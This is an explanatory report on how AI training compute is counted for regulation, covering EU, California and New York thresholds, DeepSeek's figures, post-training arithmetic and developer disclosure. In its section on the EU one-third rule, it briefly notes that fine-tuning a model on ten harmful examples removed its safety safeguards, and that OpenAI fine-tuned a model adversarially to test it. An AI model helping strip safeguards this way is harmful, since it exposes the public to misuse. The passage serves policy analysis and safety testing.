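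Erben and colleagues advise against any exemption for safety training, because it often also makes a model more capable and no one can separate the two effects cleanly. Casper and colleagues recognise this difficulty and would require the developer to justify each exemption in a report that an auditor could check.

That report, one of their four other principles, would list each item of cost and compute separately and explain every estimate and omission. Developers could use reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable. For instance, a company that buys outputs from another company's closed model does not know how much compute produced them, but it can estimate the amount from the price.

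Casper and colleagues also want separate limits on cost and compute, with a law's requirements applying to a developer that exceeds either one. Human-written data is expensive but takes almost no compute, while machine-written data is cheap but takes a lot, so a developer could stay under a single limit by replacing one with the other. They also want regulators to update the limits and the counting rules regularly, perhaps every quarter or half-year.

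Counting everything makes it hard to divide work that several models share. If the invented developer distilled its parent model into five products, each product's total would include the parent's full 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Together, the five totals would count 2 × 10^26 FLOP for work the company did once. Dividing the parent's compute by five would avoid this, but then a model's training compute would fall whenever the company released another one. Experiments and basic research raise the same problem. Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is inevitable and rely on the itemised report to make it visible.

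People also disagree about what the number is for. Erben and colleagues want it to indicate how capable a model is likely to be. Failed runs are mostly irrelevant for that purpose, because a developer that wasted 2 × 10^25 FLOP on mistakes has not built a more dangerous model than one that succeeded at the first attempt. The upstream total better measures what it took to produce the model, and it is much harder to shrink by relabelling work. An itemised account would serve both purposes, since anyone with the five entries for the invented model can work out its total under any of the rules.

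### The thresholds in EU and US law

The lowest of the three main thresholds, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model is general-purpose under the AI Act. The Commission normally regards a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds this level and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, gives the draft threshold as 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised it after deciding that some of its reference models were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research. The new threshold is the compute typically used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

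The 10^23 threshold is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its developer trained it with 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold can be. The 10^25 threshold for systemic risk has more legal force, since the Act itself presumes that a model above it matches the most advanced models in capability. A provider can still contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 because they expected 10^25 to capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

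California and New York both set their threshold at 10^26 operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Counting integer operations prevents a developer from avoiding the threshold by training in whole-number arithmetic. The total must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

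The California definition does not mention synthetic data, distillation or experiments. The word "include" does not make its list complete, so the law could be read as either counting or excluding them. The ambiguity makes no difference for totals at a tenth of the threshold or less, such as the invented model's first three. For a model ten times as large in every respect, the listed activities would come to 8 × 10^25, below the threshold, and private synthetic data would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26, above it. A court or the state's attorney general would have to decide whether that model was covered.

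The bill defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to train a model past the threshold. On a plain reading, a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is not a frontier developer, because it has not used that much compute itself, even though the model's total is above 10^26. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions, taking into account how simple they are to apply and whether outsiders can verify the result.

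New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on the same date, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. It originally had a wider reach in one respect, because its definition explicitly covered models produced by distillation, according to the National Law Review. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the original test as requiring both more than 10^26 operations and compute costs above $100 million. That is narrower than the proposal by Casper and colleagues, in which exceeding either limit would be enough.

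Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The final version follows California's definition of covered models, which has neither a cost test nor a distillation clause.

### What DeepSeek's figures covered

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a well-known cost figure for its V3 model that depends on which computation it counted. The model's technical report, from December 2024, gives a total of 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of NVIDIA's H100 made for the Chinese market. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, extending the context took 119,000 and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour to get $5.576 million.

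The report states that this covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The dollar figure is therefore roughly the cost of the compute used to update V3's parameters. The reported hours are plausible for that work. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Doing this in the reported hours means the chips ran at about 35% of their 16-bit peak speed.

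The EU's cumulative total would be higher because it includes the compute for generating the private outputs that DeepSeek used to post-train V3. These came from an internal model in its R1 series, and DeepSeek did not publish the compute for generating them. V3 would reach the 10^25 threshold only if generating them took about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, twice as much as pretraining, which is very unlikely for data used in such a short post-training stage.

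Casper and colleagues use V3 as an example of a misleadingly narrow count, arguing that its true cost was much greater than $6 million because DeepSeek left out the training of the R1 parent. DeepSeek's later figures for R1 suggest that this omission was smaller than they assumed. In a September 2025 *Nature* paper, its researchers put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, again at $2 per chip-hour. If V3's parent cost about as much, and also started from V3's pretrained parameters, including it would add roughly 5% to V3's cost. However, the parent was an earlier, internal model, and DeepSeek has not published its compute or said enough about its origins to confirm this. The experiments that DeepSeek openly excluded are more likely to account for a large difference between the reported and true cost.

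The $294,000 figure is also incomplete. It covers 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero, a forerunner that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, 5,000 hours for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 hours for R1 itself, but not the pretraining of V3, the model from which R1-Zero and R1 both started. Adding V3's pretraining and context extension brings the total to about $5.9 million, 20 times the published figure. The $294,000 is the cost of turning an existing model into a reasoning model. It is not R1's training compute under any rule in the table, because they all include pretraining. DeepSeek did include R1-Zero, whose outputs supplied some of R1's first training examples, although the EU's exclusion for parent models would arguably have let it leave R1-Zero out.

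In January 2025, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, estimated DeepSeek's total capital spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, including well over $500 million for GPUs. The total is nearly 290 times the published cost of V3, but the ratio does not measure how much DeepSeek left out, because the total is the purchase price of hardware that the company could use for years and for many models. The V3 figure covers only the rental value of 2,048 chips for the roughly two months it took to train that model.

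## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Post-training took only about 0.2% of the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3, so omitting it would barely have changed the total. Its importance has changed more since 2024 than that of any other work a training compute figure can omit. Developers now do far more reinforcement learning, and readers cannot infer how much from the number of pretraining tokens.

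### The arithmetic of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, so it takes about 6 × *P* × *D* FLOP. *D* again counts every pass through the data, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds up the lengths of all the examples and multiplies by the number of passes. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and a million examples of 2,000 tokens each, two passes make 4 billion training tokens and take 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 4,000 times as much.

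Reinforcement learning costs more per training token because the model has to write its own training data. Generating an attempt takes a forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, before any parameter changes. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts the two parts separately:

C ≈ 2 × P × (tokens generated) + 6 × P × (tokens trained on)

If the developer trains once on every attempt, the total is 8 FLOP per parameter per token, and generation accounts for a quarter of it. Some methods also run each attempt through a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning, to keep the model being trained from drifting too far from it. This adds another forward pass and brings the total to 10 FLOP per parameter per token.

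Generation takes more compute than the updates once the model generates over three tokens for every token it trains on. This happens easily because developers discard many attempts. In one common method, the training program compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, their scores give the model no difference to learn from, and the developer may discard the whole group.

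Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model makes 64 attempts at each of 500,000 problems, and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long. That is 3.2 × 10^11 tokens. The developer trains once on an eighth of them, or 4 × 10^10 tokens:

- generation: 2 × 10^11 × (3.2 × 10^11) = 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP;
- updates: 6 × 10^11 × (4 × 10^10) = 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

Generation makes up 73% of the total of 8.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Applying 6 × P × D to the tokens used for training would leave it out entirely. Generation's share is even larger on hard problems. If the model needs 100 attempts to get one correct answer, and the developer trains once on that answer alone, generation takes about 33 times as much compute as the update.

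An outsider can rarely do this calculation for a real model. Developers often publish the number of pretraining tokens, but they usually don't publish the number of discarded attempts, which is recorded in their training logs. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) took the prompt and response lengths from the training logs and added a separate term for attention, which matters more when attempts are long.

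Chip-hours are a poor substitute for a count of operations. Generating attempts took 87% of the energy in the post-training of Olmo 3's larger "Think" model, but by the formula it would account for only 25% of the FLOP if the developer trained once on every attempt. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time idle while parameters load from memory. Multiplying reinforcement-learning hours by the utilisation of the pretraining run would therefore overstate the number of operations.

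Reinforcement learning can also take place during pretraining. *RLP* (2025) describes a method in which the model generates several chains of thought as it works through ordinary text. Processing 170 million input tokens this way took about as much compute as ordinary training on 6 billion, so an estimate based only on input tokens would be about 35 times too low.

### The 2024 case for counting only pretraining

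Heim and Koessler recommended that compute thresholds ignore post-training. They noted that fine-tuning usually took about 1% of pretraining compute, and no more than about 14% in any case they knew of except a small robotics model. Scaling laws, the measured relationships between compute and a model's prediction error, described only pretraining compute, so there was no empirical basis for a threshold on pretraining and fine-tuning compute combined. They also thought counting fine-tuning compute would be impractical, because developers and their customers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and someone would have to measure and report every version.

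They considered post-training important, citing estimates that it could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Their advice was to account for this when setting the level of a threshold and to run safety tests on the enhanced model.

The argument that post-training is small enough to leave out was true of the models of the time, but it no longer holds for all models. The argument from scaling laws remains stronger. Researchers now study how performance grows with reinforcement learning compute, but *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026), which tested ways of dividing a post-training budget on mathematical problems, does not claim a general law across tasks, models and feedback systems. Nobody can yet say how many operations of pretraining one operation of reinforcement learning is worth. But leaving post-training out treats that value as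 zero, which is harder to defend than treating it as one. Counting is also practical for a company that runs one large reinforcement learning stage on its own model, because it has the logs. The burden that Heim and Koessler had in mind comes mostly from counting the many small modifications made afterwards.

### How large post-training has become

The best-known evidence of the shift toward post-training is an outside estimate, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). It argues that OpenAI produced a better model with a smaller final training run by using more compute for post-training. Most earlier language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers worked out how to scale up the training of reasoning models, which generate long chains of reasoning before they answer. Epoch estimates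 that these methods let a developer use about a tenth of the pretraining compute and get the same performance.

It gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a model with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would perform as well. Post-training's share of the total cost rises from 1% to 9%, although spending on it stays the same. These figures are not estimates of what OpenAI paid. In a note, Epoch puts the training cost of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at around $500 million and expects GPT-4.5's to be slightly lower. Epoch also warns that the tenfold saving is based on limited data and varies with the benchmark.

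Epoch suggests that OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5, or to something larger, because it had too little time. Reinforcement learning takes many experiments to get right, each experiment takes more compute on a larger model, and good training problems take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. This explanation is plausible, but it infers a company's motives from outside. Epoch's conclusion that GPT-4.5's final run was larger, which it calls "very likely", is better supported.

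Epoch expected the drop in training compute to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. After that, it could grow only as fast as the developer's total compute budget. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

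xAI made the strongest claim by a developer. When it released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said that it had run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with more than ten times as much compute as before. It did not give a number of operations, and "scale" could refer to chips, chip-hours or FLOP. If xAI meant equal chip-hours, reinforcement learning probably used fewer FLOP than pretraining, because chips do less arithmetic per hour while they generate text.

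DeepSeek was more specific about V3.2, a December 2025 model. The technical report puts the post-training budget at more than 10% of the pretraining cost. The table compares this with earlier figures.

| Model | Post-training as a share of pretraining | Measured in | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language models before late 2024 | About 1% | Compute | Outside estimate (Epoch AI) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | Chip-hours | Calculated from developer's statement |
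| DeepSeek-R1, including R1-Zero | 5% | Chip-hours | Calculated from developer's statements |
| Olmo 3 | 16%, including mid-training | GPU-hours | Calculated from Morrison and colleagues' measurements |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10% | Cost | Developer's statement |
| Grok 4 | "Pretraining scale" | Not stated | Developer's statement |

DeepSeek's three figures are the most useful here because they come from one company and show at least a fiftyfold rise in about a year. They don't show that post-training is now as large as pretraining across the industry. Only xAI's claim suggests that post-training has become that large, and it is the vaguest claim in the table.

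It is unclear whether some published compute figures include post-training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 2.1 million H100-hours for the "training run" of the larger of two downloadable models. This figure appears in the subsection on pretraining. The next subsection describes reinforcement learning similar to that used for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and gives no compute figure.

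The architecture method does not show whether the 2.1 million H100-hours include reinforcement learning. At 35% utilisation, they come to 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is enough to pretrain the model, which has 5.1 billion active parameters, on about 85 trillion tokens, more than five times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI says only that the dataset had "trillions of tokens". The hours may include reinforcement learning, or utilisation may have been much lower than 35%, as it was for Microsoft AI's mixture-of-experts model.

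### Several models on one base

A developer can build several products from one pretrained model. A compute figure for one product may cover the shared pretraining, the training added for that product, or both.

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a base model, then another 5 × 10^23 to make a chat model from it and, separately, 3 × 10^24 to make a reasoning model. It could truthfully report 3 × 10^24 (the added training), 8 × 10^24 (the base model) or 1.1 × 10^25 (both) for the reasoning model, and only the last is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Adding the totals for the two products counts the base model twice, which gives 1.95 × 10^25 when the developer used only 1.15 × 10^25.

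DeepSeek's $294,000 figure for R1 covers only the training added to an existing base model, while the figure of 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP for Microsoft AI's model covers only the base model, MAI-Base-1. Microsoft AI then used reinforcement learning to train three specialists, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, and combined their abilities in MAI-Thinking-1. A full account of the final model's training compute would include all three. Under the EU's counting rules, the specialists' training compute would count toward the total if their parameters were averaged, but not if they were distilled into a new model.

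Researchers who compare training methods can avoid the confusion by reporting compute both with and without shared pretraining. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) plots its results against each total, and the shared pretraining for its small model took about 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP. A company could publish both totals for each product.

The European Commission's guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduced in full, treat everything a provider builds on one large pretraining run as the same model, before and after release. A provider below the threshold must therefore track the compute used in later training and notify the Commission within two weeks if the total passes 10^25 or the provider learns that it will. Read literally, the guidelines would also extend the systemic-risk duties to the invented chat model because it shares a base with the reasoning model, even though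 the chat model's own total is only 8.5 × 10^24. The annex on training compute has no rule for adding up two branches.

### The EU's one-third rule

The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Orrick points out that the test never applies to the original provider.

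The limit is relative because fine-tuning on a given amount of data takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed limit would include light changes to large models and miss heavy changes to small ones. According to the European Commission, a company that passes the limit has to document only its own changes and the data used for them. If the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the new one does too, and the company takes on the additional duties for such models.

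A modifier that neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. This fallback can be far stricter than the main rule. For an original trained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP and not classed as posing systemic risk, the limit would be 2.3 × 10^24 if the modifier knew the figure and 70 times lower if it could not even estimate it. A developer that keeps its compute secret can thus bring customers under the AI Act's duties when they use less compute to modify the model. The fallback would also change if the legal thresholds changed. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 figure, but that it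 had not committed to doing so.

DeepSeek's figure of 147,000 chip-hours for R1 covers only the training added to the V3 base model. A company that fine-tunes R1 and mistakes this figure for the total would set its limit at 49,000 chip-hours, but the limit is nearly a million when the base model's training is included.

For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", but its annex does not specify whether this includes generating the attempts used in reinforcement learning. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter run worked through earlier was a modification of another company's model whose training compute is unknown. The updates alone took 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is under the fallback limit of 3.3 × 10^22. Adding the compute used to generate the attempts that the developer kept brings the total to 3.2 × 10^22, still just under the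 limit. Adding the discarded attempts brings it to 8.8 × 10^22, which is over the limit and would make the company a provider.

Critics can object that compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. DeepSeek turned V3 into a reasoning model with about 5% more training compute, and another company could have done the same while staying far below the one-third threshold. Removing safeguards takes much less compute. Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Even fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b on 10 million tokens would take only about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the lower fallback limit.

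The Commission's one-third figure is only indicative. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a legal commentary, likewise describes the assessment of a "significant change" as case by case, so a small training run with a large effect could still qualify. The rule also determines who must document a model and manage its risks, but someone who removes safeguards to cause harm is unlikely to comply. The Commission justifies the limit partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the systemic risk. This implies that the original provider remains responsible for the risks of smaller ones. OpenAI tested such a modification by fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that the model still did not reach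 the level it calls "High" capability.

That reply works only if the original provider must assess systemic risk. If the original model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP and the Commission has not designated it, neither company has to run such tests. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the one-third threshold and says it may change its approach as technology and the market develop. Testing capabilities would detect changes like R1's more reliably than counting operations, but someone would have to test every fine-tuned version, which is the burden Heim and Koessler wanted to avoid.

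## What developers publish about their compute

The EU set a fallback limit because a company that modifies someone else's model often cannot find out how much compute went into the original. Most of the training figures that can be checked are for models anyone can download, not for developers' closed flagship models. Inference figures are scarcer, and some of the most informative come from a company's application to sell shares.

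### How OpenAI stopped publishing

Leading developers used to publish training compute routinely. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reported 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute, which readers could check from the model's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Google's paper on PaLM, its 2022 language model, gave the parameters, tokens, chips and utilisation for a run of about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

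OpenAI stopped disclosing training compute with GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute", dataset or training method, citing competition and safety. It does say that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final prediction error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, but readers can't calculate GPT-4's compute from that ratio without knowing how much the smaller models used. Two months later, Google withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2.

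The refusal ruled out both the hardware method and the architecture method, so outsiders had to fall back on news reports and test scores.

### Figures for particular models

The table collects what nine developers have published about particular models, most of which are not their newest. A dash means the developer's figures for that row do not supply the number.

| Model | Chips | Active parameters, training tokens | Training FLOP | Stages covered by the FLOP |
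|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 30.84 million H100-hours | 405 billion, 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25, stated by Meta | Pretraining |
| Meta, Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 5.0 million H100-hours | 17 billion, about 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24, calculated | Pretraining |
| Microsoft AI, MAI-Thinking-1 (2026) | 8,192 GB200s for about 510 hours | 34.7 billion, 33.55 trillion | 7.0 × 10^24, calculated | Pretraining and mid-training |
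| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2.788 million H800-hours | 37 billion, 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24, calculated | Pretraining |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 (2025) | H800s | 32 billion, 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24, calculated | Pretraining |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 2.1 million H100-hours | 5.1 billion, "trillions" | 2.6 × 10^24, if utilisation was 35% | Unclear |
| Mistral Large 3 (2025) | 3,000 H200s | 41 billion, – | – | – |
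| xAI, Grok 4 (2025) | Cluster of 200,000 GPUs | – | – | – |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | Google's own TPUs | – | – | – |
| Anthropic, Claude models | Not linked to particular models | – | – | – |

Meta stated its total for Llama 3.1 405B without a margin of error. The other totals are 6 × P × D, except for gpt-oss-120b, whose token count is too vague to use. Moonshot AI is a Chinese developer of downloadable models, and its Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion total parameters.

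Sorting the table by chip-hours would rank some models in the wrong order for total compute. Microsoft AI's main pretraining phase took about 4.2 million chip-hours, fewer than Llama 4 Scout's 5.0 million, but it used about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 50% more than Scout, because it ran on GB200s, which are much faster than Scout's H100s.

The FLOP totals also leave out most of the work done after pretraining. For MAI-Thinking-1 this is the reinforcement learning of three specialist models. DeepSeek's chip-hours include V3's short post-training stage, while the FLOP total beside them does not. None of the totals includes experiments, though Microsoft AI published enough to show how large a single one might be. It lists the smaller models it trained to try out design choices, and says that most tests of the architecture used 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter. A test on the model with 6.1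 billion active parameters, at 200 tokens each, takes

6 × (6.1 × 10^9) × (1.22 × 10^12) ≈ 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

About 160 such tests would use as much compute as the final run. A reader would need the number of tests at each size to calculate the experiments' total compute.

The last four rows cannot be converted into FLOP. Mistral, a French developer, said it trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 H200 chips, which have the same peak speed as H100s. At 35% utilisation, the 3,000 chips would perform 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days and 1.1 × 10^25 in 120. So the model could be far below the EU's systemic-risk threshold or slightly above it, depending on how long the run lasted.

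Anthropic does not disclose even the chip type, nor does OpenAI for its closed models. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, report that both companies have publicly known links to NVIDIA's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, but that neither discloses which hardware trained which model or how the work was divided. DeepSeek is usually one of the more open developers, but its disclosures have a similar gap. News reports say that it has trained models on Huawei's Ascend chips, but Ríos and colleagues did not find this in its model cards or technical reports. Among well-known developers, they could confirm Ascend training from published documentation only for Zhipu AI, another Chinese company.

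Developers sometimes disclose information about compute in financial documents. SpaceX, which now develops Grok, stated in its stock-market filing that Grok 5 "is currently being trained at COLOSSUS II", one of its data centres (quoted in Willison, 2026). In the same passage, SpaceX states that Anthropic rents capacity at both Colossus sites for $1.25 billion a month. An estimate of Grok 5's training compute that multiplied the size of Colossus II by the length of the training could therefore include compute used by Anthropic.

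### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. It used 100 indicators, each covering one kind of information about a company's practices or its flagship model. A company earned a point for each indicator on which it had disclosed enough.

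The researchers contacted 23 companies and asked each to submit a report on its practices. For six of the 13 companies they scored, including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, they had to gather the information themselves. AI agents helped with the search, and team members reviewed everything the agents found. The companies could then clarify their practices and disclose more.

Nine of the 100 indicators concern compute. They cover the hardware and computation used to build the model, the resulting energy use and environmental effects, and how the company allocates its compute. They are largely the same as in earlier editions, which covered how much hardware a company had used, who owned it and how long training took.

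| Company | Score in 2025, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| Mistral | 18 |
| Midjourney | 14 |
| xAI | 14 |

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. It fell partly because Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which all scored well below the average. But several companies that appeared in both years also lost points: Mistral lost 37, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. The changed indicators affect these numbers too, so the size of the fall is less certain than its direction.

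Participation also affects the scores. In 2024 every company in the index submitted a report, and many disclosed information for the first time, including the FLOP and hardware used for their flagship models. In 2025 some companies did not submit one, including Mistral, which lost the most points. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so a low score can mean that a company did not take part or that it chose to keep information secret.

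A company's total score is a poor guide to what it discloses about compute, because it could disclose nothing on that subject and still score 91. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, came third even though in 2025 it no longer disclosed its training compute or energy use. In 2024 it had reported 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of energy. Training compute was among the topics on which companies disclosed least, along with training data and the use and effects of models after release.

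Developers that release downloadable models are not always transparent either. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30. Meta published detailed figures for Llama, but they cover only a few of the 100 indicators.

### The audit of 4,000 open models

Ríos and colleagues studied a much larger group of models, but tried to find out only what kind of chip had trained each one. In early May 2026 they took the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and used a program to search each model card and any linked paper or code repository for signs of particular chip makers. Strong evidence, such as a mention of NVIDIA's CUDA software, was enough on its own to identify the chip maker. When the evidence was weaker, they used a language model to identify it.

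The program found no sign of the training hardware for more than 40% of the models. It found signs of NVIDIA chips for 1,581 of 3,876 models (41%), far more than for any other maker.

The true rate of disclosure is probably lower than the audit's figure. A repository may mention CUDA because the developer expects people to run the model on NVIDIA chips, not because it was trained on them. Several of the other signs, such as Apple's laptop chips and Intel's OpenVINO software, have more to do with running models than with training large ones. The audit also misses some disclosures, because the program did not track every chip maker and could miss announcements published elsewhere. Ríos and colleagues note that some hardware information appears only in Chinese-language announcements.

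The audit's standard is also very low, since a developer can meet it by saying that it used NVIDIA chips, without giving the chip model, the hours or the utilisation. Fewer than 60% of the models meet even this standard. For closed models, Ríos and colleagues cite Epoch AI's database of notable models, which lists training hardware for only 38% of them. They expect that developers reported the hardware directly for an even smaller share.

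Ríos and colleagues want developers to report the hardware used for inference too, because it can change a model's results. They cite tests by Epoch AI in which GLM-4.6, a model from Zhipu AI, scored from about 0% to 85% on the same set of science questions, depending on which company's service ran it. A score near zero suggests a faulty set-up rather than a small difference in chips. They also cite research that found differences of up to 9% in accuracy, due partly to hardware. This is a better guide to how much chips alone might affect results.

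### Inference in service

Companies that publish anything about the resources used to serve users usually give the energy for one prompt. *Measuring the Environmental Impact of Delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues at Google, 2025) puts the median text prompt in the Gemini app at 0.24 watt-hours. This count is broader than most. AI chips account for 0.14 watt-hours, and the rest goes to ordinary processors and memory, machines kept idle in case demand rises, and data-centre overhead such as cooling. Counting only the active AI chips would give 0.10 watt-hours.

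The figure can't be turned into operations without more information. An H100 running at full speed on 700 watts performs about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. If Google's chips were equally efficient, 0.14 watt-hours (504 joules) would pay for at most 7 × 10^14 FLOP. At 5% utilisation the prompt would take about 3.6 × 10^13, and at 30% about 2.1 × 10^14, six times as much. (This assumes that a chip draws the same power however busy it is, which is roughly but not exactly true.)

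The study also reports a median, which is the wrong statistic for estimating a total. If 90 of every 100 prompts use 0.2 watt-hours each and the other ten, which need long reasoning, use 10 each, the median is 0.2 but the mean is 1.18. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would then miss five sixths of the energy. Google did not publish the number of prompts, the length of the answers or the mean. The study does not cover images, video or training.

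Other companies' figures are no easier to compare. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, but he did not explain what he had averaged or which equipment he had counted. Mistral estimated that a 400-token answer from its assistant causes 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide emissions. Stating the answer's length helps, but emissions depend on the local electricity supply as well as the computation.

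Google has also published a total in tokens. In October 2025 it said that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across its products. If every token had passed through a model with 50 billion active parameters, that would be

2 × (50 × 10^9) × (1.3 × 10^15) = 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP a month,

more than three times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. With 5 billion active parameters it would be a tenth of that. Google runs models of many sizes and has not said how the tokens divide among them.

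DeepSeek's much fuller account, *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025), covers 24 hours of serving those two models in late February 2025. An average of about 1,814 H800 chips processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. DeepSeek reused earlier results for 342 billion of the input tokens, leaving 434 billion input and output tokens to compute. With 37 billion active parameters, that comes to about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

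At that rate, serving the models for about 100 days would take as many operations as V3's pretraining. The service used about 43,500 chip-hours a day, so it would match all 2.788 million chip-hours of V3's official training in 64 days. The chip-hour comparison gives a shorter time because the chips achieved lower utilisation in service, about 21% of their 16-bit peak compared with about 35% in training.

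DeepSeek's account covers inference on its own website, app and paid service. It leaves out inference by other companies, which also run the models because they are downloadable. The account describes a single day, soon after DeepSeek became famous. DeepSeek mentioned that it moves chips to research and training at night, when fewer people use its products, so nobody could have worked out how much compute it used for customers from the number of chips it owns.

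### Anthropic's stock-market filing

A company must publish its accounts before it offers shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results on 2 November, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The prospectus gives compute in dollars. According to *Anthropic's IPO* (Daily Sabah, 2026), the costs include fees to cloud providers, data-centre space, equipment leases and energy.

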